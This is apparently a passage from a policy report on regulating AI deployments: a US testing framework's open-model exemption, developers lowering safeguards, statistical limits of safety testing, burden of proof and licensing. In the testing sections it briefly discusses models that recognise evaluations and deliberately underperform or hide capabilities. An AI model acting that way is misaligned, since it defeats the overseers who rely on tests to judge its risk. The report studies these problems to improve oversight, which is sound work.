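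On 4 August officials showed the resulting framework to AI companies. It covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to the sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework stated that it placed no restrictions on open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed the exemption with three people who knew the policy. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that the exemption included Chinese open models.

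The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting told companies they were considering whether to include open models. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a WIRED story reporting that by 13 August the White House was preparing to include open models with frontier-level capabilities. All these accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the public could not check them against the framework, which the White House had still not released when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September.

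There was a practical case for leaving out Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary programme "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. Such a programme depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, and Chinese companies have little reason to seek it. But this does not explain why American open-weight developers, who do have reason to seek it, should also be exempt. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, warned that the policy could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

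Critics wanted the government to use its control of the American market. MacCarthy proposed requiring every model sold there, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with US safety protocols. He thought this would give China a reason to negotiate common limits, which the exemption took away. Amodei also called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, responded to calls for regulation in general by saying it would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours. Even if he is right, that is no reason to treat open and closed models differently.

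By December, Congress had three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Any such regulator would need money, and the existing federal testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). With so little funding, the centre may be unable to monitor many systems that a larger body could, and a policy of regulating only what can be monitored would leave those systems unregulated too.

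### Lowering standards because others are unsafe

Some developers treat other developers' unsafe systems as a reason to relax their own standards. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has said that OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another frontier developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

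Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved in a similar direction. The October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that when careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

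Both companies are applying the marginal-risk argument to themselves, and it has some merit. If attackers can already get everything they need from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will inconvenience its customers and stop few attacks. But only some harm depends on the least safe system available. Relaxing a safeguard increases other harm, including accidents, whatever the rival does.

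OpenAI's conditions are useful but leave much to its own judgement. Public notice lets outsiders challenge a decision, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the evidence about a rival is good enough. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but its standards could still fall close to the rival's level. If a second company then used OpenAI's new level as its own baseline, standards could fall across the industry in small steps that each looked harmless.

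Anthropic's position is easier to defend for a single company than for a government. A company that pauses alone may lose its influence to less careful rivals, and it has no power to make them stop. If every developer reasons this way, none will pause, even if all would prefer a general pause to a race. A government can require all the developers in its jurisdiction to stop, so it has this excuse only when the rivals are outside that jurisdiction.

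## The case for a stricter uniform standard

The public has an interest in the total risk from all deployments, but a regulator's rules can change only the part that comes from monitored ones. This is the main argument for a stricter uniform standard, such as the limit of 0.0005 that kept the running example within its budget of one serious incident a year.

A regulator could reach the same total with a different standard for each kind of system, but firms would then try to qualify for the loosest one. A company might relabel its medical chatbot as a wellness assistant, for example. Having many standards also prevents comparison, as developers' own safety policies show. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers measure marginal risk against inconsistent baselines. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's threshold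 for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks compares it with a world without generative AI.

Two models released in April 2026 show the effect of letting each company set its own thresholds. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" capability, added safeguards and started an access programme for vetted users. Mythos Preview did better on the test but crossed no threshold, because Anthropic's policy had none for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum standard that would have applied to both models. They warn that without one, companies will feel pressure to match the weakest policy among their competitors.

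This is a good argument for a common standard, but it could be strict or lenient. The reason to make it stricter has to be the risk from the unmonitored systems, and the regulator doesn't know how large that risk is.

### Setting a margin when q is unknown

The standard of 0.0005 assumes that q, the annual risk at an unmonitored deployment, is 0.003. If the regulator knows only that q lies between 0.001 and 0.005, it can plan for the midpoint, which again gives 0.0005, or for the top of the range, which leaves no achievable standard.

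Planning for the middle value of q treats errors in either direction as equally bad. If q is 0.001, the expected number of incidents is 0.6 a year, and firms will have paid for more safety than the budget required. If q is 0.005, the expected number is 1.4. These errors average out across the possible values of q, but if q really is 0.005, expected incidents will exceed the budget every year until the regulator finds out.

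Planning for the worst case means accepting no overshoot, even if avoiding it closes 800 useful deployments. It also makes the policy depend on the top of the range, which is probably the figure with the least evidence behind it. If the regulator's advisers had guessed 0.004 for the top, the standard would be 0.00025, but a guess of 0.005 would shut down the industry.

A regulator can also choose how confident it wants to be of staying within budget. The table assumes that every value of q in the range is equally likely and that keeping a deployment at probability p costs $100/p a year, as before. All the figures are illustrative.

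| Chance of staying within budget | Value of q planned for | Standard for monitored systems | Total compliance cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003 | 0.0005 | $160 million |
| 75% | 0.004 | 0.00025 | $320 million |
| 90% | 0.0046 | 0.0001 | $800 million |
| 95% | 0.0048 | 0.00005 | $1.6 billion |
| 100% | 0.005 | None | Closure of all 800 |

The cost of greater confidence rises quickly. Tightening the standard from 0.001 to 0.0005 costs $200 million for each expected incident it prevents. Going from 0.0005 to 0.00025 costs $800 million per incident, and going from 0.0001 to 0.00005 costs $20 billion. A regulator would have reason to go that far only if it considered a serious incident extraordinarily harmful.

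Uncertainty about q does not always justify a margin. In the earlier case, where the harm from one more incident rises in proportion to the expected total, the best standard is about 0.00088 whether the regulator knows that q is 0.003 or knows only that q averages 0.003. The extra harm if q is high and the reduced harm if q is low cancel out. An extra margin for uncertainty makes sense if harm accelerates more sharply than this, for instance because hospitals cope well up to some number of attacks and then cannot cope at all.

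The regulator can also revise the margin as it learns from incidents, if investigators can trace them to their source. It would learn little from one year of data. The 200 unmonitored deployments have an 82% chance of getting through a year without an incident if q is 0.001, and a 37% chance even if q is 0.005. Over ten years the regulator would expect two incidents in the first case and ten in the second, which is enough to tell them apart fairly reliably, but ten years is a very long time in AI.

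### Turning the standard into a test

A developer cannot apply a limit of 0.0005 until someone specifies how to check it, and existing thresholds are little help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used to describe help with biological weapons, identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification procedure modelled on aviation. First, a public authority announces the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. For a car's automatic braking system, those conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the camera. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher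 than the announced limit.

The second stage uses a statistical tool called RoMA, which takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. On small networks where researchers could calculate the exact rate, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of it.

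RoMA needs only black-box access, so a regulator could use it on a closed model. But it suits camera systems better than chatbots. Its formal guarantee depends on the scores passing the bell-curve test, and they often failed when researchers added typing errors to language model prompts. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the announced range, so it leaves out most misuse.

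gRoMA's margin for sampling error is also very cautious because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for almost any pattern of results but requires a lot of data. Even if every result were perfect, certifying a limit of 0.001 with 95% confidence would require about 1.5 million sampled inputs, and a limit of 0.0005 would require about 6 million. The limit in the braking example, one failure in a billion hours, would require more than a billion billion. Levy and Perl present that example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real braking system.

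For misuse, Anterola and colleagues start from the harm a model makes possible. They build on the six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which runs from describing attack scenarios to estimating how much AI adds to them. For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm from a success. An evaluator calculates this with and without the AI model, takes the difference, and adds up the differences for all types of attack. The result is then multiplied by a number representing how easily attackers can get at the model. Public API access counts as 1. These are the figures for a model as capable as Mythos Preview:

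| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Added cyber harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.0 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.0 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophic incident. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them. Under this method, a single limit on harm can produce different rules for the same model, which might pass if only vetted customers can use it and fail if anyone can download it. The method also attributes harm from unmonitored copies of a model to the firm that published it, instead of spreading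 that harm across every monitored firm.

Anterola and colleagues make clear that the multipliers are guesses, and they want audits to replace them. The total also depends on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime that could be five times too high or two times too low. A more serious problem is that, under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm through a public API, mostly by helping with phishing and other common crimes. A $1 billion limit would therefore forbid public access to much weaker models too. Either the assumptions greatly exaggerate the harm, perhaps because they leave out AI's benefits to defenders, or the limit is far too strict to use.

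Their proposed cyber threshold avoids the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated attack within a fixed number of attempts and a fixed amount of computing. The lower confidence bound on its success rate must be above zero. This rule is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, but it doesn't, because a single success always puts the bound above zero. Ten attempts can also miss a real danger, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any numerical threshold.

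### How much evidence a stricter standard needs

The simplest way to test a limit on failures is to run many trials and require that none fails. If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, the tester chooses n so that this chance is 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

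A standard of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a standard of 0.0005 takes about 6,000. If each trial were one deployment running for one year, the 800 monitored deployments would take a little under four years to meet the first standard and seven and a half to meet the second. Pooled figures cover only the average deployment, so one bad system among 799 good ones could go unnoticed. Developers would also have replaced most of the AI models long before seven and a half years had passed. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes tying each certificate to a fixed version of a system and giving it an expiry date. This is sensible, but evidence collection would have to start again with each new version.

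A system that only just meets the standard will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is exactly 0.0005, it has a 5% chance of completing 6,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it must be about 13 times safer than the standard requires. The tester can allow a few failures, but must then run more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows that the number needed rises rapidly as a system's observed failure rate approaches the limit.

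Evaluators test AI models with prompts because nobody can wait for thousands of deployment-years. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts they need. The first column of results in the table shows how many harmless answers in a row are needed to keep an unsafe model's chance of passing below 5%. The second shows how many would shift the odds 100-fold in favour of the model being half as dangerous. The row for 0.0005 gives the results of the same formulas for the tightened standard.

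| Rate of harmful answers | To keep false passes below 5% | To shift the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 915 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.0005 | 5,990 | 18,414 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used one, has 520. A perfect score on AdvBench is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but a model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of getting a perfect score.

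These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, and test prompts seldom are. Test writers often produce many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. With 25 versions of each prompt and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, 2,995 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. Testers must also fix the pass mark before they see the results. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which gives the same figures of 299 and 2,995 for AI used in engineering, warns that choosing the pass mark from the test data changes the calculation.

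A more basic assumption is that test prompts resemble what people will ask. Kaur compared two test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Real attackers' prompts may resemble the tests more than ordinary users' queries do, but there is no large public collection of them to check. Even if the test prompts matched real ones perfectly, the tests would give the regulator a rate of harmful answers per prompt, while its standard is a rate of serious incidents per deployment per year. To convert one into the other, the regulator would have to know how many dangerous requests a deployment receives and how often a harmful answer leads to a serious incident.

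Developers may also choose test conditions that favour their systems. deVadoss suggests fining them if the mix of tasks they declare differs from what the deployment actually receives, and drawing secret audit samples from real traffic so that a system cannot recognise the test. Repeated attempts also make a test easier to pass. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. deVadoss proposes giving each firm a single allowance for mistaken passes across all its deployments. He has tried these ideas only on synthetic data.

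Regulators can sometimes learn more from each trial. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if a developer can prove mathematically that a program is safe in 90% of the cases it will face, testers need only a tenth as many trials to cover the rest. Nobody can yet prove such things about a large language model, but a developer might prove that the software around it prevents an AI agent from making a payment without a password.

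Testing a model with skilled attackers can be far more informative than testing it with a list of prompts. In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failure of that campaign is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary test. But to establish the 90% success rate, evaluators must first try the campaign on a model they know to be dangerous, and the result will mislead them if the new model recognises the test and hides what it can do.

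A third approach is to test safeguards separately. Suppose each deployment receives one dangerous request a year, which causes an incident only if a filter misses it and a human reviewer approves it. If each safeguard fails at most 2% of the time, the probability that both fail is at most 0.0004, which is below 0.0005. It takes 149 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a safeguard meets the 2% limit, so about 300 trials across both safeguards could replace 6,000, with slightly less confidence overall. This works only if the two safeguards fail independently, and a request disguised well enough to get past the filter may fool the reviewer too.

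*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers estimate the chance that a released system will fail in a way they have never seen. A developer could release the system once this chance is low enough. The estimate helps developers decide when to stop testing, but it excludes known failures, which can still cause serious incidents if their fixes don't work.

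A standard can become too strict to verify. Verifying the 0.00005 standard, which gave the regulator 95% confidence of staying within budget, would take about 60,000 deployment-years without an incident, or 75 years with 800 deployments. Even if every deployment were 20 times riskier than that standard allowed, there would be a 45% chance of no incidents in the first year. Honest firms would spend $2 million each to comply, and the regulator would struggle to tell them from firms that spent $100,000. The regulator would do better to set a looser limit it can test, or to require particular safeguards and check that they are in place.

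### Who pays, and how much

Under the tightened standard, a bank with a careful chatbot pays an extra $100,000 a year because of other people's systems. That is unfair, but the regulator can decide who pays separately from who has to act. Since the whole public benefits, the government could give each of the 800 operators $100,000 from general taxation. It could also charge developers whose published models end up on private servers, since those developers have more to do with the problem than the bank does. Neither solution helps if the tighter standard isn't worth its cost, as in the earlier case where every incident does equal harm.

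A uniform standard costs more than it needs to, because safety is cheaper for some firms than for others. Suppose that 400 of the monitored deployments can keep their incident probability at p for $20/p a year, while the other 400 pay $180/p. The average is still $100/p. If all 800 must meet 0.0005, the first group pays $16 million in total and the second pays $144 million. A regulator could instead require 0.00025 from the first group and 0.00075 from the second. This would keep the expected total at 0.4 incidents but cut the cost from $160 million to $128 million.

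The regulator might not know which firms have high costs, and every firm has a reason to claim that it does. The regulator could set one standard and let firms trade allowances. At a price of about $80,000, each low-cost firm could sell half its allowance to a high-cost one, and each would be $40,000 better off. But trading relies on measuring risk well enough to know what a firm is selling. A firm needs about 12,000 clean trials to show that it has reached 0.00025, twice as many as for the uniform standard. Patients at a hospital that bought allowances might also object to facing three times the risk that customers of a bank do. In this example, $32 million a year may be a reasonable price for a rule that is simpler to check and gives everyone the same protection, though it may not be if firms' costs differ much more than they do here.

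The last objection is that politics will decide the margin. Firms will argue that q is 0.001, which would require no tightening, and campaigners will argue that it is 0.005, which would require closing the industry. Nobody has inspected the unmonitored systems, so neither side can prove the other wrong.

Levy and Perl accept that the limit is a value judgement and think the public should make it openly. They compare it with a speed limit, which also reflects how many accidents society will tolerate in exchange for faster travel. Developers already make such judgements with less scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for how it sets its risk tolerance and criticised its use of undefined words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to validate developers' decisions about acceptable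 risk before release.

Putting the judgement in numbers at least lets others dispute it. In Kaur's method, the evidence a regulator demands depends on how likely it thought the model was to be unsafe before seeing the evidence, and how much worse it considers a wrong approval than a needless delay. If it starts from even odds and considers a wrong approval 100 times worse, it needs evidence that shifts the odds 100-fold, or 9,204 clean trials at a rate of 0.001. A critic who thinks the ratio should be 10 can then calculate that 4,602 trials would be enough.

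The regulator can do the same for the margin by publishing its range for q, the confidence it wants and a date for review. In the running example, each fall of 0.001 in the estimate of q would relax the standard by 0.00025. Once adopted, that rule would limit the room for lobbying and give monitored firms a reason to help find out how dangerous the other systems are.

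## The case for treating uninspected systems as unsafe until shown otherwise

A stricter uniform standard burdens careful firms because of risks that others take. A regulator could instead presume that any system it cannot check is unsafe until the holder shows otherwise. The holder usually knows far more about its system than the regulator does, and can often arrange an inspection. If the holder does not produce adequate evidence, the regulator refuses permission to deploy or sets tighter limits on use.

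A regulator can treat uninspected systems as unsafe until shown otherwise without believing that most of them are dangerous, because the rule is about who has to prove what. Many people who have never taken a driving test could drive safely, but the law keeps them off the road until they pass one.

### Four ways to apply the presumption

The bluntest version is a ban, under which nobody may run a system that no evaluator has examined.

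A licence condition lets each holder lift the restriction by supplying evidence, and the licence can confine a system to particular uses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a graded form, in which a system that has not yet demonstrated its safety gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves provisionally into the next, more restricted tier. Licences can also lapse, as an airworthiness certificate does if the owner stops maintaining the aircraft according to the rules. Under the expiring certificates that deVadoss proposes, a firm that ran a system past the expiry date would have broken a specific duty, so its victims would not have to argue in court about whether it had been reasonably careful.

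A capability ceiling lets uninspected systems run as long as they are weak. A regulator could measure capability by the computation used in training, which is easier to check than behaviour. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would forbid any model that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train until countries agreed to lift the cap. Developers well below the cap would only need to give credible estimates of their computation to avoid his strictest liability rules. He accepts that better algorithms will let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so regulators may have to lower the ceiling over time.

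Stricter liability leaves everyone free to deploy but changes who pays. Aguirre wants developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems to pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault, unless an approved safety case shows that the system deserves ordinary treatment. With the earlier illustrative figures of $100 million of harm per incident and a safety cost of $100/p a year, a firm that must pay for all its harm will minimise:

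100/p + 100,000,000p

The firm's best choice is p = 0.001, the same standard the regulator would have set, and the regulator doesn't have to measure p to get it. But this works only if victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm can pay. A firm with only $25 million to lose would choose 0.002. Aguirre himself thinks liability is the wrong tool for preventing very large disasters and wants licensing used instead.

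Few laws treat uninspected AI systems as unsafe until shown otherwise. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that audits of AI systems produce reports rather than licences, and that AI has nothing like an airworthiness certificate. That is broadly true of general-purpose models, though medical regulators do approve AI systems sold as medical devices. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and require changes, but it has to start the process itself. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that a proposed AI Liability Directive would have gone further. It would have let courts presume some facts against a defendant unless the defendant disproved them, but the EU withdrew the proposal.

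### What a firm's silence reveals

Economists have a theory of why it can be reasonable to think badly of someone who says nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best by telling the whole truth.

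Milgrom reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and mentions a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as one application. He calls the listener's attitude "extreme skepticism".

The same reasoning applies if the regulator starts with averages. Suppose four firms run systems with annual incident probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 1,000. Each firm can cheaply prove its figure, and each wants the regulator to think its risk is low. The regulator assumes that any firm yet to prove its figure has the average risk of all such firms.

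| Round | Firms still silent | Risk assigned to each, per 1,000 | Firms that then disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | None |

Firms 1 and 2 disclose because their risk is below the average of 2.5. The average among the remaining firms is then 3.5, which gives firm 3 a reason to disclose as well. Firm 4 gains nothing by disclosing, but it is the only firm left, so the regulator now knows every firm's risk without having forced an inspection.

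This happens only if the firms care what the regulator concludes. If a bad assessment had no consequences, all four could stay silent without losing anything. Presuming that uninspected systems are unsafe creates those consequences, because a firm that the regulator thinks is dangerous loses its permission or faces tighter limits.

Disclosure also has to be cheap. Suppose a firm loses $100,000 for every 0.001 of risk the regulator assigns it, and proving its true risk costs $60,000. Firms 1 and 2 still disclose, but firm 3 would save only $50,000 by disclosing, so it stays silent and the regulator cannot tell it from firm 4. If proof costs $120,000, only firm 1 discloses. At $160,000 no firm discloses, so the regulator learns nothing from a firm's silence.

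The last condition is that the regulator can verify what it is told. Milgrom points out that for his result to hold, the listener must be able to check each statement and also tell when the speaker is withholding information. This is hard to achieve for AI, because a developer can run a hundred evaluations and submit only the ten that went well. Milgrom also studies a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. An evaluator with 20 business days is in much the same position.

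*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a further problem with tests that sometimes give no answer, which is that a seller with a bad product can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. Suppose four more firms join the example with the same four risks, but inconclusive tests leave them unable to prove anything. Firms 1 and 2 disclose as before. The other six have an average risk of about 2.8 in 1,000, so firm 3 now prefers to stay silent, and firm 4 looks safer than it is. The new firm with a risk of only 1 in 1,000 looks nearly three times as dangerous as it is. If the regulator presumed the worst of every silent firm, firm 3 would disclose and firm 4 would no longer look safer than it is, but the regulator would treat that new firm as four times as dangerous as it is.

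Grossman suggests that sellers can instead offer a warranty when quality is hard to verify but failure is easy to see. Buyers should be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full one. Similarly, an AI developer that cannot prove its system is safe could promise to pay for serious incidents and buy insurance to back the promise. If insurers refused to cover the system, the regulator would also have some evidence about its risk.

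### When a passed test should count as proof

A regulator that demands evidence must decide what counts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a good evaluation result shows little unless the assumptions behind it hold. They list three for an existing model: evaluators have thought of every important way the system could cause harm, a system that fails the test task also cannot do the real one, and evaluators have drawn out the system's full ability.

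Predicting the dangers of future models requires seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for a developer to stop. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to guarantee this, because a model might gain the skills that serve as warning signs at the same time as the dangerous ones.

Under this proposal, developers would publish these assumptions and justify them to independent experts. Development would stop if a developer provided no list or the experts found its justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. This reverses the usual practice, in which a developer runs some tests, finds nothing alarming and proceeds.

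Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about misuse. For instance, evaluators could test a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored API. If the evaluators cannot get dangerous help from the model, ordinary users probably can't either. But Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify the assumptions about harm that an AI system might cause on its own initiative, since the system might find a method no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test. Evidence that frontier models increasingly recognise tests has since made this worry more serious.

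Taken literally, the proposal would halt work on any system that might cause harm autonomously, because nobody can currently supply the required proof. Some people would welcome that, but a regulator that adopted the rule should openly call it a ban and defend it as one. A milder version would base the restrictions on which evidence was missing. For example, a developer that could not justify its assumptions about autonomous harm could still deploy the system with a human approving each consequential action.

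### Making unsafe firms stay out of the market

Some applicants will be unsafe and hope to pass by luck. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can design rules that deter these firms from applying without deterring any compliant firm. In their model, a firm pays an entry fee and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to its test results. The licence must be worth no more than the fee, on average, to any non-compliant firm, and more than the fee to every compliant one.

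Suppose the fee is $1 million, a firm that passes can earn $20 million, and a firm that fails earns nothing. The regulator wants a failure rate below 0.001 and requires 2,995 trials without a failure, as in the earlier discussion of testing.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average earnings before the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.25% | $50,000 |
| 0.001 | 5% | $1 million |
| 0.0005 | 22% | $4.5 million |
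| 0.0001 | 74% | $14.8 million |

A firm whose system has a failure rate of 0.002 would lose about $950,000 on average by applying, so it doesn't apply, even though the regulator knows nothing about the firm in advance. A more valuable licence requires a stronger deterrent. If a licence were worth $5 billion, the regulator would need either a fee of $250 million or about 8,500 clean trials.

The main theorem in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* identifies the requirements for which such a scheme can exist. If several systems each fail the requirement, any random mixture of them must fail it too, and a technical condition must hold for systems exactly on the boundary. A limit of 0.001 on the average failure rate qualifies, because a mixture of two systems with failure rates above 0.001 also has a failure rate above 0.001.

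Many natural requirements don't qualify. Suppose a rule says that a system for reading medical scans must be at least 80% accurate for men and at least 80% accurate for women. One model scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a firm that sends each scan to one of the two at random gets 82.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model.

No scheme can handle this perfectly, because average earnings from the mixture lie between the average earnings from its two parts. A fee high enough to deter a firm from offering either failing model alone must also deter it from offering the mixture, even though the mixture complies with the rule. Lowering the fee enough to admit the mixture makes at least one of the failing models profitable too. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists of separate requirements typically have this flaw. A regulator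 can treat all such mixtures as failures, which excludes some compliant firms, or replace the checklist with a single weighted average. The weighted average lets good results for one group make up for poor results for another, which may be what the rule was meant to prevent.

The problem is less severe in practice than in the theorem, which applies to a licence that depends on a single piece of evidence. A regulator that collects many results for each group can usually tell the mixture from its parts.

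The scheme relies on firms calculating their expected profit and knowing roughly how safe their systems are, so it would not deter an overconfident start-up from applying. A company that uses a model only internally earns no licensed revenue, so the regulator would have nothing to withhold.

### No exemption for open weights

Aguirre insists on "no exemption from safety criteria for open-weight models". He wants regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrail that can be removed from a widely available model. He also wants them to assume that closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure. A developer that keeps its weights private would therefore have to show that it can protect them.

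Under the same criteria, a weak open-weight model could pass easily if tests showed it was harmless even without its safeguards. But Aguirre would require a "non-removable killswitch" in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. No known method can stop people from removing a killswitch once they can edit the weights, so in practice his requirements would rule out open-weight models of that kind.

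That outcome is harsh but consistent, because a developer's evidence of safety that depends on a filter no longer applies once someone deletes the filter. Supporters of open weights can reasonably ask the regulator to count the benefits of publication when it decides how much risk to accept, but they have a weaker case for asking it to accept less evidence about the risk.

### Holders who cannot or will not supply proof

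Presuming that uninspected systems are unsafe has no effect on anonymous operators until someone finds them, because they do not apply for licences. In the running example, suppose that identifiable companies run 100 of the 200 unmonitored deployments at an annual incident probability of 0.001, while anonymous operators run the other 100 at 0.005. The average is still 0.003. The presumption would persuade the companies to come forward, so the regulator could check 900 deployments. But the companies' deployments were already fairly safe, and the anonymous operators would still cause 0.5 expected incidents a year. To stay within its budget of one expected incident a year, the regulator would have to hold each of the 900 to a probability of about 0.00056, only slightly looser than the 0.0005 it needed before.

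The presumption would still help in smaller ways. A cloud company could refuse to host an unlicensed system, and a prosecutor who found one could act without first proving it was dangerous.

Small developers have the opposite problem. The regulator can find them, but they may be unable to afford proof of safety. Testing costs about the same for a firm of any size, while the benefit of passing grows with the firm's sales. In the disclosure example, a start-up with a tenth as much at stake would save at most $30,000 by disclosing, so it would not pay $60,000 for proof even if it were the safest firm. The entry fee creates a similar problem. A firm with a failure rate of 0.0005 profits on average but has a 78% chance of losing its $1 million, a loss that a large company can absorb but a start-up may not survive.

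The regulator can reduce this burden by requiring proof only above a capability threshold, or by paying for small firms' tests. It can also let firms that use a model rely on the developer's evidence. If a developer has already proved what its model can do, a clinic that uses the model through an API should only have to show that its own use is safe.

Some firms have good reasons to keep information confidential. A hospital's logs contain patient records, and a full account of a system's weaknesses could help attackers. Barnett and Thiergart exempt assumptions from publication if they would alert malicious people to new threats. A regulator should therefore draw no conclusion from a firm's refusal to publish. It has much better grounds for suspicion if the firm also refuses a confidential examination by someone with suitable clearance. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than firms may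 suggest, because Singh and colleagues' scheme needs only the system's outputs, not its weights.

### What the burden of proof did in drug regulation

American drug law shows both the value and the drawbacks of this approach. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

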